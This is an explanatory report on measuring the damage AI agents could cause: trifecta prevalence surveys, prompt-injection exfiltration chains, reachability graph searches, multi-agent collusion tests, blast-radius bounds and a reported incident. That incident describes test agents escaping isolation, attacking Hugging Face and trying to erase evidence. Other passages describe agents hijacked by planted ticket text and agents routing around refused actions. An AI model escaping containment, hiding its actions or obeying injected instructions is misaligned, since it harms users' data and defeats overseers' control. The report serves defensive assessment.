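Estimates of how common the condition is range from almost none to almost all, depending on whether researchers count servers or agents. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools. A language model labelled each tool as reading outside content, reading private data or sending data out, and three reviewers checked the labels. The team then tested the 5,666 suspect tools and found that 1,062 worked as described, or 8.7 percent of all tools. The true figure is probably higher, because about 30 percent of the servers required accounts or tokens that were hard to obtain, and others wouldn't run.

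Only two servers (0.15 percent) had all three abilities, but people usually connect several servers. Based on Zhao and colleagues' counts, a user who picked servers at random would have all three abilities about 4 percent of the time with five servers and 21 percent with ten. The actual rates are probably higher, because real users don't choose at random and many applications have their own tools for reading files and web pages.

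Zhao and colleagues also built ten chains of three tools, nine of which crossed servers, and tried each ten times with automatic execution on. Nine chains stole data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that always failed combined tools with unrelated purposes, including one for naming music collections. In a separate test of one chain, with the same permissions throughout, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack, while attacks on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in most configurations.

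The security company Pynt studied 281 MCP configurations. According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article about the study, 72 percent exposed at least one sensitive capability, and 9 percent also accepted untrusted input. Pynt estimated how the risk grows as users add servers but didn't publish its formula, so others can't check the estimate.

The highest figure comes from an assessment of whole agents. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 products from public evidence and called the trifecta "nearly universal". Adversa AI, the security company behind the project, says 98 of the 100 had it in their default settings. SecurityWeek reports that the two exceptions were a general assistant and a data engineering agent. Adversa AI sells protection for agents, and its figure does not account for safer settings a customer might choose.

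*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of agents in use, found that 69.0 percent of systems retrieve confidential data and 65.5 percent take in users' input as it arrives. Because these shares add up to 134.5 percent, at least 34.5 percent of systems must do both. However, about half of the systems serve a company's own employees, whose input may be trustworthy. The survey doesn't report how many systems can also send data out.

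### If most useful agents meet the condition

A check that flags 98 of 100 agents can't help a company choose among those 98. It may also seem to forbid the abilities that make agents useful, since an email assistant has to read strangers' messages, see private ones and send replies. Meta concedes that some of the most sought-after uses, such as agents that work in the background without human approval, don't fit its rule.

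Willison replies that a company can usually narrow the outward channel without giving up much else. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in ChatGPT in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound requests. It doesn't stop hidden instructions from reaching the model, but it makes stolen data harder to send. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, says the mode sacrifices some functions and suits people at elevated risk, not everyone. Neelou and colleagues also recommend starting by restricting outbound traffic and giving each task its own identity with only the permissions it needs.

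Another option is to keep all three abilities and have a person approve risky actions, but people are poor at this when requests are frequent. Willison reports a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request during a work session. Only 13.6 percent refused it. Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode, which screens actions automatically, would have blocked 89 percent of those requests, which still lets through about one in nine.

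The argument against treating the trifecta as decisive is that newer models resist attacks better. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent, which matters when an attacker can send thousands of emails at almost no cost. Willison wants independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that a project's instructions present as a routine step.

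Making an agent more resistant to attacks lowers the chance of theft but doesn't change the agent's permissions. An assessor can compare two flagged agents by what each could leak and how fast. If the shop limits get_customer to the person who opened the ticket, a successful attack yields only data the attacker already has, instead of putting all 10,000 customers at risk.

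## Tracing chains of actions that totals miss

A label check can show that an agent has the capabilities needed for a theft, but not how the theft would happen or what else the agent could do along the way. To find that out, an assessor has to trace what each action makes possible next. A weighted total can't capture this, whatever the weights, and an example with three tools proves it.

### Why no choice of weights works

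A total adds a fixed amount for each tool. If w(t) is the weight of tool t and T(S) is the total for a set of tools S, adding t raises the total by the same amount whatever else S contains:

T(S with t added) − T(S) = w(t)

Harm doesn't behave this way. Suppose an agent has some or all of the support agent's read_ticket, get_customer and send_email tools, and the only harm that counts is a stranger stealing customer records. Suppose also that customers can't edit their own records. With the earlier weights of 1, 1 and 5, the possible sets are:

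| Tools the agent has | Weighted total | Records a stranger could steal |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | 1 | 0 |
| get_customer | 1 | 0 |
| send_email | 5 | 0 |
| read_ticket, get_customer | 2 | 0 |
| read_ticket, send_email | 6 | 0 |
| get_customer, send_email | 6 | 0 |
| All three | 7 | 10,000 |

Adding send_email always raises the total by 5, but it raises the harm only if the agent has both of the other tools, and then by 10,000 records.

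Different weights wouldn't help. For the total to equal the harm in the first three rows, every weight has to be zero, and then the total in the last row is zero too. Extra terms for dangerous pairs don't help either, because every pair in the table is harmless. Flagging any total above 6 would pick out only the full set in the table, but it would also flag the reporting agent, which scores 20 on the same weights and can't send data to anyone outside the company.

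Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point using rules that state which abilities together produce which others. In the smallest example, two abilities are harmless on their own, but an agent with both gains a forbidden third. This couldn't happen if every rule required only one ability, because anything the pair could reach, one of them could reach alone. Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that security researchers have studied the effect for decades. Joint requirements are also common in ordinary work. Of 900 recorded tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks, 42.6 percent included a step that needed several earlier results at once, though this figure doesn't measure how often such combinations do harm.

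### Arguments, order and repetition

Checking sets of tools would catch the last row of the table, but it can't distinguish theft from ordinary work. The support agent uses the same three tools in the same order whether it is answering a question about a parcel or leaking another customer's record to a stranger. Only the arguments differ, namely which customer the agent looks up and which address it writes to.

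Order matters when one action removes something that another relies on. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that compresses an important document into a ZIP archive, deletes the original as a duplicate, and later deletes all ZIP files to save space, which destroys the last copy. If the agent had made the same three calls but cleared out the ZIP files first, the archived copy would have survived.

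A limit on each call does not cap the total loss from repeated calls. One mistaken refund costs the shop up to $200, and fifty cost up to $10,000. A label check that flags combinations of tools would miss this because only one tool is involved.

### Harm from acceptable parts

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often agent skills that pass a safety check individually fail it in pairs. They collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for agents. A program searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight abilities, such as reading files or contacting the network, and checked for ten forbidden combinations of them. They then applied the same rules to every pair of the 651 skills that passed, as if a user had installed both. Of the 211,575 pairs, 47,075 (22.25 percent) failed. Checking skills one at a time would miss all of these.

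Most of the warnings were false alarms. With help from two language models, a person reviewed 200 of them and confirmed 39. After weighting the forbidden combinations by how common they are, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2 percent of warnings are valid. Assuming that multiple warnings about the same pair are either all valid or all false, they estimate that about 4 percent of pairs are risky. At that rate, a user who picked ten of the 651 skills at random would have 45 pairs, of which an average of 1.8 would be risky.

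Installing a risky pair of skills didn't make models more willing to do harm. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download a program and run it, and varied only the skills they had. The models agreed in 17 of 18 attempts with no skills, and in 11 of 18 with a pair of skills that makes this possible. The models had no working tools, so the test recorded only their answers. Even so, the result supports measuring possible damage separately from the probability of misbehaviour.

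Li and colleagues studied sequences instead of pairs. Their 483 test cases, in simulated settings such as banking, travel and office work, are chains of two to six tool calls in which every call but the last is harmless by itself. A language model first ran each chain in the simulated environment to confirm that it worked. The agent under test then received a conversation in which the earlier steps appeared to have been completed, and an attacking model had up to three turns to persuade it to make the last call. The attack succeeded in 91.2 percent of cases on average, and in more than 90 percent for seven of the eight agents.

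That rate is probably higher than real attackers would achieve. The agents didn't carry out the earlier steps themselves, and the attacking model knew every tool and all the data in the environment. Attackers without that knowledge did substantially worse. The agents included GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken. Li and colleagues argue that access controls miss these chains because they judge one call at a time. However, all the defences they tested work through the agent's instructions, so the results don't show how many chains a check on each call would have let through. A prompt telling the agent to weigh harms against benefits cut the success rate by up to 28.8 percentage points on the first turn, but this reduction shrank sharply once the attacker adapted.

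*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) examines changes that build up in files. An agent that can list, read and write files handles a series of office requests, one of which would make a file unsafe, for example by removing the human approval requirement from software release settings. A run counts as a failure only if the file ends up unsafe. Across nine models, 44.4 percent of 1,403 scored runs failed, and the rates ranged from 20.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Harmful requests succeeded more often after several harmless turns than at the start of a conversation, though the two groups used different scenarios, which may explain part of the gap.

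Unlike most steps in a STAC chain, the harmful request in these tests is recognisable on its own, so checking each write could catch it. The tests are more useful for showing what weighted totals miss. With the earlier weights, the three file tools score 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, but one write to the approval settings can let unreviewed software into a company's live system.

### Searching for what the agent can reach

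Counting the sequences of calls an assessor would have to test ranks the agents in the same misleading order as counting their tools. If each agent can use any of its tools at each step, the support agent has 6^5, or 7,776, sequences of five calls, and the reporting agent has 20^5, or 3.2 million. The coding agent has one, because every step is a call to its shell.

It also leaves out the tools' arguments. Four of the support agent's tools act on a chosen customer, and with 10,000 customers there are 40,002 possible calls at each step. That makes about 10^23 sequences of five calls, not counting different refund amounts or email wording. Testing them all at a thousand sequences a second would take about three trillion years.

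Most of those sequences differ in ways that don't matter. An agent that looks up a customer twice gains nothing from the second lookup. A graph search avoids this repetition by recording what the agent has gained instead of the steps it took. Each node is a state of access, meaning everything the agent, or someone directing it, can read, change or use at that point. Each edge is an action that gains or moves something, such as a record, a credential or money. The measure is what the agent can reach from its starting state.

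*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* describes each tool by listing what it requires and what it produces, which suits this search. The search has four steps.

1. Write down the starting state, including anything an outsider can place where the agent will read it.
2. For every action, write down what it requires and what it produces. Include the actions of other systems that respond to the agent.
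3. Find the actions whose requirements the current state meets, and add what they produce to the state.
4. Repeat step 3 until it adds nothing new, then compare the result with a list of outcomes that the agent must not be able to cause.

This is much faster than testing sequences. Spera shows that the time it takes grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) proves that the problem is equivalent to evaluating rules in Datalog, an established logic language for querying databases, so assessors can use existing algorithms.

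For the support agent, suppose a stranger has a customer account, can see their own record, and knows the address of the warehouse inbox that triggers shipments. The shop numbers its records in order, so the agent can request any of them. Suppose also that the agent obeys any instruction it reads. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic because the aim is to find out what the agent could do. The search starts with the stranger's ticket in the queue.

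| Step | Action | Requires | What the stranger gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_ticket | A ticket in the queue | Control of the agent's next calls |
| 2 | get_customer | Step 1 | Any customer's record, but only inside the agent's session |
| 3 | issue_refund | Step 1 | Up to $200 a call, with no total |
| 4 | update_customer | Step 1 | The power to change any record, including by adding instructions for the agent |
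| 5 | delete_customer | Step 1 | The power to erase any record permanently |
| 6 | send_email to the warehouse | Step 1 | Goods, because the warehouse software ships them |
| 7 | send_email to the stranger | Steps 1 and 2 | A copy of any customer's record |
| 8 | get_customer in a later session | Step 4 | Control of the agent while it is answering someone else |

The agent has the same tools in the later session as in the first, so step 8 leads only to outcomes already in the table, and the search stops. Eight entries cover what the assessor would otherwise have to find among the sequences.

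The assessor can then change the agent on paper and repeat the search. These are the results for the theft of another customer's record:

| Change to the support agent | Weighted total | Can the stranger still get the record? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Yes, by email |
| Remove send_email | 15 | Yes, if the agent copies it into the stranger's own record |
| Limit get_customer to whoever opened the ticket | 20 | Yes, in a later session |
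| Limit both get_customer and update_customer in this way | 20 | No known route |

In the third version, the limit on get_customer stops the immediate theft but not a delayed one. The stranger's ticket can still make the agent plant an instruction in another customer's record, as in the earlier example of stored text. When that customer next opens a ticket, the agent emails the record to the stranger.

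The weighted total falls only for the second version, which doesn't prevent the theft, and it stays at 20 for the last version, which does. A label check flags all four versions. The search also shows that in the last version the stranger can still obtain refunds and goods and have records deleted.

### Attack graphs and the limits of the search

The method comes from network security. Dacier and Deswarte introduced the privilege graph, in which each node is a privilege and each edge is a weakness that lets someone with one privilege gain another. Attack graphs extend this to an intruder's possible routes through a whole network. *Model-based Cybersecurity Analysis* (Enoch, Ge and colleagues, 2021) contrasts attack graphs with attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the different ways of achieving it but don't explicitly show the order of the steps. The underlying question dates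 to 1976, when Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a user could acquire a particular right through a series of permitted changes. They found that this is hard to decide in general unless the system's rules are restricted.

Attack graphs of large networks grow exponentially, a problem known as state explosion. The support agent's search avoids it by assuming that nobody ever loses what they have gained. This is reasonable for a stolen record but works less well for the ZIP archive, where the harm is losing the last copy. The search would show that the agent can delete both the original and the archive, but it couldn't distinguish the harmful order from the harmless one without tracking what exists at each moment. If each of 10,000 customer records could be untouched, copied, altered or deleted, there would be 4^10,000 states.

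An assessor can often reduce the number of states by grouping things the agent can treat in the same way. With one entry for the stranger's own record and one for everyone else's, there are 4^2 = 16 states. Enoch and colleagues describe a similar method for networks, with one layer for the connections between machines and another for the weaknesses inside each machine.

To decide which tools to separate, an assessor can look for minimal dangerous sets, which become safe if the agent loses any one tool. The number of sets to check grows quickly, from 63 for six tools to more than a million for twenty. Each check is quick, because it takes one search with the whole set and one more with each tool left out. This is true under Spera's own definition of a minimal set, so the paper can't be right to class the check as computationally hard.

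More seriously, the search follows only the edges someone has written down. If the shop identifies customers by the sender's email address, and a stranger can forge that address, the last row of the table above is wrong. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) adds that edges between skills depend on the task, the session's memory and the results of earlier steps, so a graph drawn for one task may lack edges that exist in another. An assessor who finds no route can therefore conclude only that none is known.

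Software can suggest edges that people miss. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), an AI agent lists each tool's effects and requirements, then adds an edge between two tools if an effect of the first can satisfy a requirement of the second. Following these edges gives longer sequences, including combinations of services that nobody has used together before. A path isn't necessarily harmful, since the same one may serve an ordinary request, as in the parcel example. Because each edge joins only two tools, it doesn't show when an action has several requirements that must be met together, so an assessor has to check that every requirement on a path holds.

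Because a shell is a general-purpose tool, the coding agent's graph has only one edge, from the starting state to everything its account can do in the shell. An assessor learns more by building the graph from credentials, as in the privilege graph. If the shell can read a file that contains a database password, the password gives access to the database, which may hold a key to another system. Each of these steps is an edge the assessor can test.

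### Chains that cross agents

When a company runs several agents, a chain of actions can pass from one to another. An agent that can't read a payroll file may be able to approve another agent's request to read it. An agent can also influence another by writing to a document the other reads, or by sending it a message. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately can miss these links. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a test for them, based on four definitions.

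- **Distance.** Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree of divisions, departments and teams. The distance between two actions on different resources is F × 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources. F runs from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources.
- **Influence.** An arrow runs from agent U to agent V if U can write to something that V reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The greatest distance between their relevant actions must also reach a threshold, θ, that the company chooses.
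- **Effective autonomy.** This is the set of an agent's own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.
- **Collusion.** Two agents meet this condition in any of three cases. U can approve V's access and also influence V, or U can approve V's access and V can influence U. In the third case, U can influence V, and their effective autonomy covers two areas that company policy keeps apart.

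Parisel calls the distance a "compositional blast radius", but it measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation, not how much damage an action could do. With an F of 1.75, for example, a finance resource and an engineering resource in the same division (depth 1) are 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219, apart, while two resources in the same team (depth 3) are about 0.014 apart.

A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a chosen budget, the company has explicitly allowed every arrow, and no two agents meet the collusion condition.

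Parisel proves that, under these definitions, the distance between two actions never exceeds the longer of their distances to any third action. Any budget therefore sorts the company's resources into separate groups, and an agent stays within the budget only if everything in its effective autonomy falls in one group. Parisel also proves that adding agents to a group or lowering θ never removes a finding of collusion, so an assessor can look for collusion by testing pairs of agents instead of every possible group.

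Parisel's worked example has ten invented agents, a threshold of about 0.219 and a budget of 0.5. Two agents exceed the budget through their own permissions. Four others stay well within it but form two colluding pairs. In one pair, the first agent writes the evidence that the second reads before deciding whether to release something to the first. The shop would have a similar arrangement if a second agent approved refunds after reading the support agent's notes. Each refund would then require both agents to act, but the support agent could steer the second agent's decision.

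The threshold can hide this case. If both refund agents work only on resources within one team, the distance between their actions is about 0.014. That is below the threshold in Parisel's example, so there is no arrow and no finding, although one agent approves the other's payments. Setting θ to zero would restore the arrow, but it would also add many more arrows to review.

The theory also leaves out order and time. Reading a customer's record and deleting it have a distance of zero because both actions concern the same resource. The sensitivity labels don't cover financial loss or interrupted service. People have to supply the tree, the labels and the approval relationships. Parisel leaves testing the accuracy of the findings to future work.

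Spera handles groups more simply, by pooling all the agents' abilities and running one search on the result. This would catch the refund pair however far apart they are, but it also flags agents that cannot affect each other. An assessor could run the pooled search first, then use Parisel's arrows, with θ at zero, to set aside combinations that no chain of influence connects.

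## Bounding the worst case with methods from reliability engineering

Tracing an agent's routes shows which harmful outcomes it could cause, but not how much damage would build up before somebody stopped it. Engineers who run large online services have long worked on a similar problem. They expect parts of every system to fail, so they limit the damage each failure can do. Their methods can cap some of the losses an agent could cause, although they developed many of them for software bugs and overloads, which don't pursue goals.

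### Blast radius in operations and cloud security

In slides for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Kang (2025) defines blast radius as the "maximum impact that might be sustained" when a system fails. Engineers often compare containing a failure to dividing a ship's hull with bulkheads, so that a breach floods only one compartment. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) applies the comparison to faults such as bad software updates. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book by Google staff, applies it to attackers as well.

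The closest software equivalent of a compartment is a cell, a complete copy of a service that handles some of the requests and shares no data with the other copies. A thin routing layer sends each request to the right cell, for example by customer number. In AWS's example, ten cells handle 100 requests, so a failure in one cell leaves 90 percent of requests unaffected. If the online shop divided its 10,000 customers equally among ten copies of the support agent, each with its own credential, a faulty copy could damage at most 1,000 records.

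Engineers also introduce changes in stages, starting with a small part of the system. Google recommends running at least two independent copies of a service, trying each change on one of them, and forbidding updates to both at once. The shop could give a new tool to one copy of its agent first. Staging catches common faults better than rare ones. If one ticket in 10,000 makes the agent misuse the new tool, a trial of 1,000 tickets has about a 10 percent chance of including such a ticket.

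Separate accounts limit what an intruder gains from taking over one program. Google runs different programs under different service accounts because whoever controls a program can use everything its account allows. A program that handles photos and one that handles chat messages should have separate accounts, even if the same team runs both. Google also separates access by location and by time, regularly replacing credentials so that stolen ones stop working.

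A rate limit refuses or delays requests above a set number per minute. Google applies quotas to its own automation and forbids any automated action that changes several applications at once. For large automated changes, it suggests a "change budget" that only a person can increase once the automation has used it up.

A circuit breaker automatically cuts off calls when something looks wrong. In ordinary software, the usual trigger is a run of failed calls. For the support agent, it could be five refunds within ten minutes, after which an employee would have to switch refunds back on.

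Engineers also cause faults on purpose to test whether the protections work. Google distinguishes chaos engineering, which looks for unknown weaknesses in a system, from validation, which checks a specific property, such as whether a boundary still blocks a forbidden operation.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, apply this approach to agents by nesting the limits. They start with an isolated process, then restrict files, network access and the rate of calls, and finally cap the budget. They point out that the "full-auto" mode of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, is acceptable only because a sandbox bounds the damage.

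### A bound on the loss

For losses that come from repeating an action, the simplest bound is:

maximum loss = value per action × actions per minute × minutes until the agent is stopped

The support agent can pay up to $200 per refund. If it can issue ten refunds a minute and the shop takes an hour to stop it, the maximum loss is $200 × 10 × 60 = $120,000.

Now suppose the payment system refuses all refunds after the first $2,000 each day, and the agent can't change that setting. The agent would reach the cap within a minute, and the loss for the day would stay at $2,000 however fast it worked. The shop could then bound its daily loss using the cap it chose, without relying on uncertain estimates of the rate and the time.

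The cap bounds the loss only if the payment system applies it correctly. If the system checks the day's total, pays, and only then updates the total, fifty simultaneous refunds could all pass the check and cost $10,000. To prevent this, the system should reserve each amount before paying it. A cap that resets at midnight also allows $4,000 within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period prevents that.

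The shop also has to decide what happens if the system can't read the total. Google describes the same choice for access lists that fail to load, where a system can allow every request to keep the service running or deny every request to keep it secure. The $2,000 bound holds only if the system denies refunds until it can read the total again.

A circuit breaker doesn't replace the cap, because an agent or an attacker can stay below its threshold. One $200 refund every three minutes would never trigger the breaker described above, but it would cost the shop $96,000 a day.

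### Known terms and guesses

| Term | Value | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per refund | $200 | The refund tool rejects larger amounts | Known, once a test confirms it |
| Refunds per minute | 10 | The observed speed of one agent | A guess, unless the payment system enforces a limit |
| Minutes until stopped | 60 | An assumption that somebody notices | A guess |
| Daily cap | $2,000 | The payment system refuses further refunds | Known, once a test confirms it |

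An agent can act faster than its observed speed, and more than one copy may be running. Twenty copies that each issue ten $200 refunds a minute would pay out $40,000 a minute. A rate limit therefore has to cover all copies and credentials together.

The time until the agent stops is usually the least reliable estimate, because it includes the time to notice the problem, decide what to do and cut off access. The hour in the example is optimistic for a shop that checks its refunds only at the end of each month. With the daily cap, the agent could pay out $62,000 in a 31-day month before anyone checked. Without the cap, the formula gives about $89 million, so the limit would be the balance of the refund account.

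People can also see a problem without recognising it. In a security exercise that Google describes, testers attached an unauthorised wireless device to equipment in a data centre. When they came back for it, a technician had neatly tied up its cables, apparently assuming it belonged there.

Cutting off access may take longer than switching the agent off. Jarmak describes a worker program that keeps trying to make changes because it hasn't been notified that another program has taken over its job. Only a check at the system it is changing stops it. For the support agent, the bound has to cover the time until the payment system starts refusing its calls. If the shop disables the agent's account but the payment system accepts existing tokens for another hour, the bound has to include that hour.

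### Losses the formula misses

The refund cap covers one route. At ten deletions a minute, the agent could also erase 600 customer records in an hour. Using the earlier estimate of $200 per wrongly deleted record, that is another $120,000, and the cap on refunds does nothing to reduce it. The agent can also make the warehouse ship goods by sending it an email. A bound for the whole agent is the sum of the bounds for every route:

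total bound = Σ min(value × rate × time, cap)

A route that nobody has listed adds nothing to this sum, even if its real loss would be the largest.

Disclosure is harder to assess because it has no agreed price. At ten lookups a minute, the agent could read 600 customer records in an hour and all 10,000 in about 17 hours. Multiplying the number of records by an average cost of compensation would hide the much greater harm to some customers, such as one whose address must stay secret from a violent former partner. An assessor should report the number of records that could leak and leave the dollar figure blank rather than enter zero.

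A cap of 300 lookups a day would increase the time needed to copy every record from 17 hours to 34 days. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to catch the leak, and a shop that reviews its logs once a month could still lose 9,300 records before the first review. Slowing the agent doesn't help when a single disclosure does the damage. If the coding agent sends a password to a stranger, the stranger can use it at once, even if the agent is limited to one message a day.

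### How agents differ from ordinary faults

AWS presents cells as protection against software bugs, failed deployments and overload. *Avoid global outages by partitioning cloud applications to reduce blast radius* (Anand and Lunney, 2025) starts from a similar list, which includes new code and configuration changes. Such faults involve no deliberate attempt to get around a boundary.

An attacker who wants data from all ten of the shop's cells can open accounts until there is one in each. If the shop assigns new accounts to cells at random, that takes about 29 accounts on average. An agent can also get around a limit without an attacker. If the payment system refuses a refund, the support agent may ask the warehouse for a replacement instead, or leave a note in the customer's record that leads another agent to pay. In ToolPrivBench, described earlier, some models used more powerful tools after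 ordinary ones failed, even though they only needed to try again.

Adding boundaries helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a restriction on files and a restriction on network access each fail on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. If half of each restriction's failures come from a shared cause, such as a fault in the machine that enforces both, they fail together on about one day in 200. Ten copies of the support agent that run on the same model also share a cause of failure.

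Reliability methods also require a list of each system's dependencies. Google, for example, works out how the availability of a service's critical dependencies affects its own. Engineers can usually compile such a list for ordinary software, although it may be incomplete. But an agent can create a new dependency while it works, for instance by saving a file in a shared folder that another agent reads. Google warns that a change to one shared dependency can spread to copies that are supposed to be independent.

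### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The tests were cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, but the agents obtained both.

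OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them (58 percent) joined the attack. If the agents had been as isolated as AWS's cells are meant to be, a failure in one would have affected only that agent. Unlike properly separated cells, the agents ran on shared research infrastructure, but the measures meant to keep them apart were evidently weaker than OpenAI had assumed.

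The incident also shows that estimates of the time until an agent stops can be very wrong. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face took three days to detect the agents and many more hours to remove them, according to Newsbeast's *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*, a Greek news report on a briefing the company gave to security professionals. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without naming the source, and OpenAI said nearly a week later that the agents were its own.

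Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide or erase evidence of their actions. An operator who relies on records that agents can alter may therefore notice a problem even later. A bound calculated for one agent over one hour would have assumed the wrong number of agents and the wrong duration.

Nobody has published a figure for the loss, but Newsbeast reports that Hugging Face's staff had to rebuild about a third of the company's infrastructure.

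Shared infrastructure was also a problem at Hugging Face. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, concludes that the intruders expanded their access through a single shared component with broader permissions than it needed. During the response, the company had to switch to an AI model running on its own servers. The group advises others to choose such a model in advance, because a commercial provider's safety restrictions may block legitimate work during an attack. A company's list of dependencies should include the tools it would use to stop an agent.

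Investigators did not have time to read all the records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no false statements in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The agents were also attempting difficult hacking tests, some with no solution, rather than answering questions about parcels, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often a shop's agent would try to get past its limits. It does show that an operator can greatly underestimate its agents' reach.

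### Do the limits still work?

The argument for these methods is that a limit enforced outside the agent doesn't depend on what the agent intends. The payment system blocks the eleventh $200 refund whether the agent has misread a ticket, obeyed a planted instruction or decided to steal. The worst case can therefore be calculated without assessing the model's character or resistance to attack.

Containment has also been tested against people who deliberately look for a way around it. Google App Engine runs other companies' code on Google's computers, so its designers had to assume that some of the code would be hostile. They removed risky functions, then added two more layers in case the first measures failed. The last layer raised an alarm and stopped any program that made an unexpected request to the operating system. Over the next five years, Google caught a few people exploiting flaws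 in the service, and the layers contained them all. This is Google's own account of a small number of cases, and the intruders were security researchers, who had no reason to do as much harm as possible.

Google argues that even imperfect compartments are useful, because an intruder searching for a way out may make a mistake that reveals the attack. That advantage is smaller when hundreds of agents search at once, and it disappears if nobody responds when the attack is detected.

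The argument against a precise figure is that it gives false assurance. A manager who reads "maximum loss $2,000 a day" may not realise that the figure excludes leaked records, deleted customers and misdirected goods. A capable agent may also find a flaw in the software that enforces the limit. OpenAI's controls on communication were meant to hold regardless of its agents' goals, but they failed.

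Strict limits also interfere with ordinary work, as Huang and Zhou acknowledge. A cap of $2,000 covers only ten refunds of the maximum size, and an attacker who used it up in the morning would leave genuine customers without refunds for the rest of the day. If employees raise the cap whenever the agent reaches it, without checking why, the maximum loss becomes whatever they are willing to approve. According to Google, restricting the values a program may send gives tighter control than restricting which functions it may call, but the complexity grows with every function and every program that calls it.

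The refund cap deserves more confidence than the isolation of OpenAI's agents. The cap limits one operation at one service, and an assessor can test it by requesting one more refund than it allows. The assessor can then rely on it to limit refunds, provided that the agent has no credential that could alter the payment system. A claim that agents cannot communicate covers every possible means of communication, including ones nobody has thought of, so no finite set of tests can establish it. It is therefore safer to treat isolation as a way of delaying a capable agent than as a bound on its reach.

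A bound should therefore come with a list of the routes it covers and the system that enforces each limit. Validation confirms the limits on that list. To look for missing routes, the shop could set up a copy of its systems, give a tester the agent's access, and ask the tester to extract as much money or goods as possible by any means. The tester would quickly reach the refund cap and then look for other routes, perhaps through the warehouse inbox. The shop should also watch what the agent does after the payment system refuses a refund, because an agent, unlike an ordinary fault, may try something else.

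## Measuring the damage agents do in tests and in use

An estimate made from an agent's permissions can be too low if nobody has noticed a route such as the warehouse inbox, or too high if a credential has expired. It also can't show which possible outcomes the agent tends to produce.

Assessors can check such estimates by running the agent in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the systems it uses, and comparing the state of the copy before and after. They can also study logs of what agents have done for real users. Sandbox tests can include attacks too risky to run on a live system, while logs cover the work people actually assign. Both methods measure realised damage, the unauthorised changes an agent made rather than those it could have made, so the results depend on the agent's behaviour as well as its permissions.

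### Comparing the state before and after

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar, and wrote 224 tasks for agents to do in them. Their software saves every table in the copy's database before and after each task, then lists the records that were added, deleted or changed. Every run starts from an identical fresh copy, so any difference comes from the agent.

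Each task lists the expected changes and the fields to ignore, such as timestamps. Any other change fails the task, even if the agent also did what the user asked. For example, if a customer asks the support agent to correct a delivery address, the expected changes are one edited field in that customer's record and one email. If the comparison also shows an edit to another customer's record, that edit is realised damage, whatever the agent tells the customer.

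An agent's own account is a poor substitute for checking what it changed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and checked the final state of the records. Many failed runs made a series of valid changes and ended normally, without an error.

A comparison finds damage only in the data it covers. Pysklo and colleagues leave out notifications and other internal effects because the agent can't see them and they don't affect whether it completes the task. Those effects may matter most for measuring damage, because a notification could go to thousands of customers or make the warehouse ship goods. A comparison also doesn't detect reading, so the support agent could look up all 10,000 customers without changing a record. It also misses any edit that the agent reverses before the run ends, although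 a customer may have acted on it. A test of damage therefore also needs a log of every call and outgoing message.

### DamageFlow and the Blast Radius Score

DamageFlow, a benchmark from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses state comparison to measure blast radius. Its paper, *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, argues that counting successful attacks hides how much the damage varies. One hijacked agent might draft an incorrect message, while another might delete the files in a code repository.

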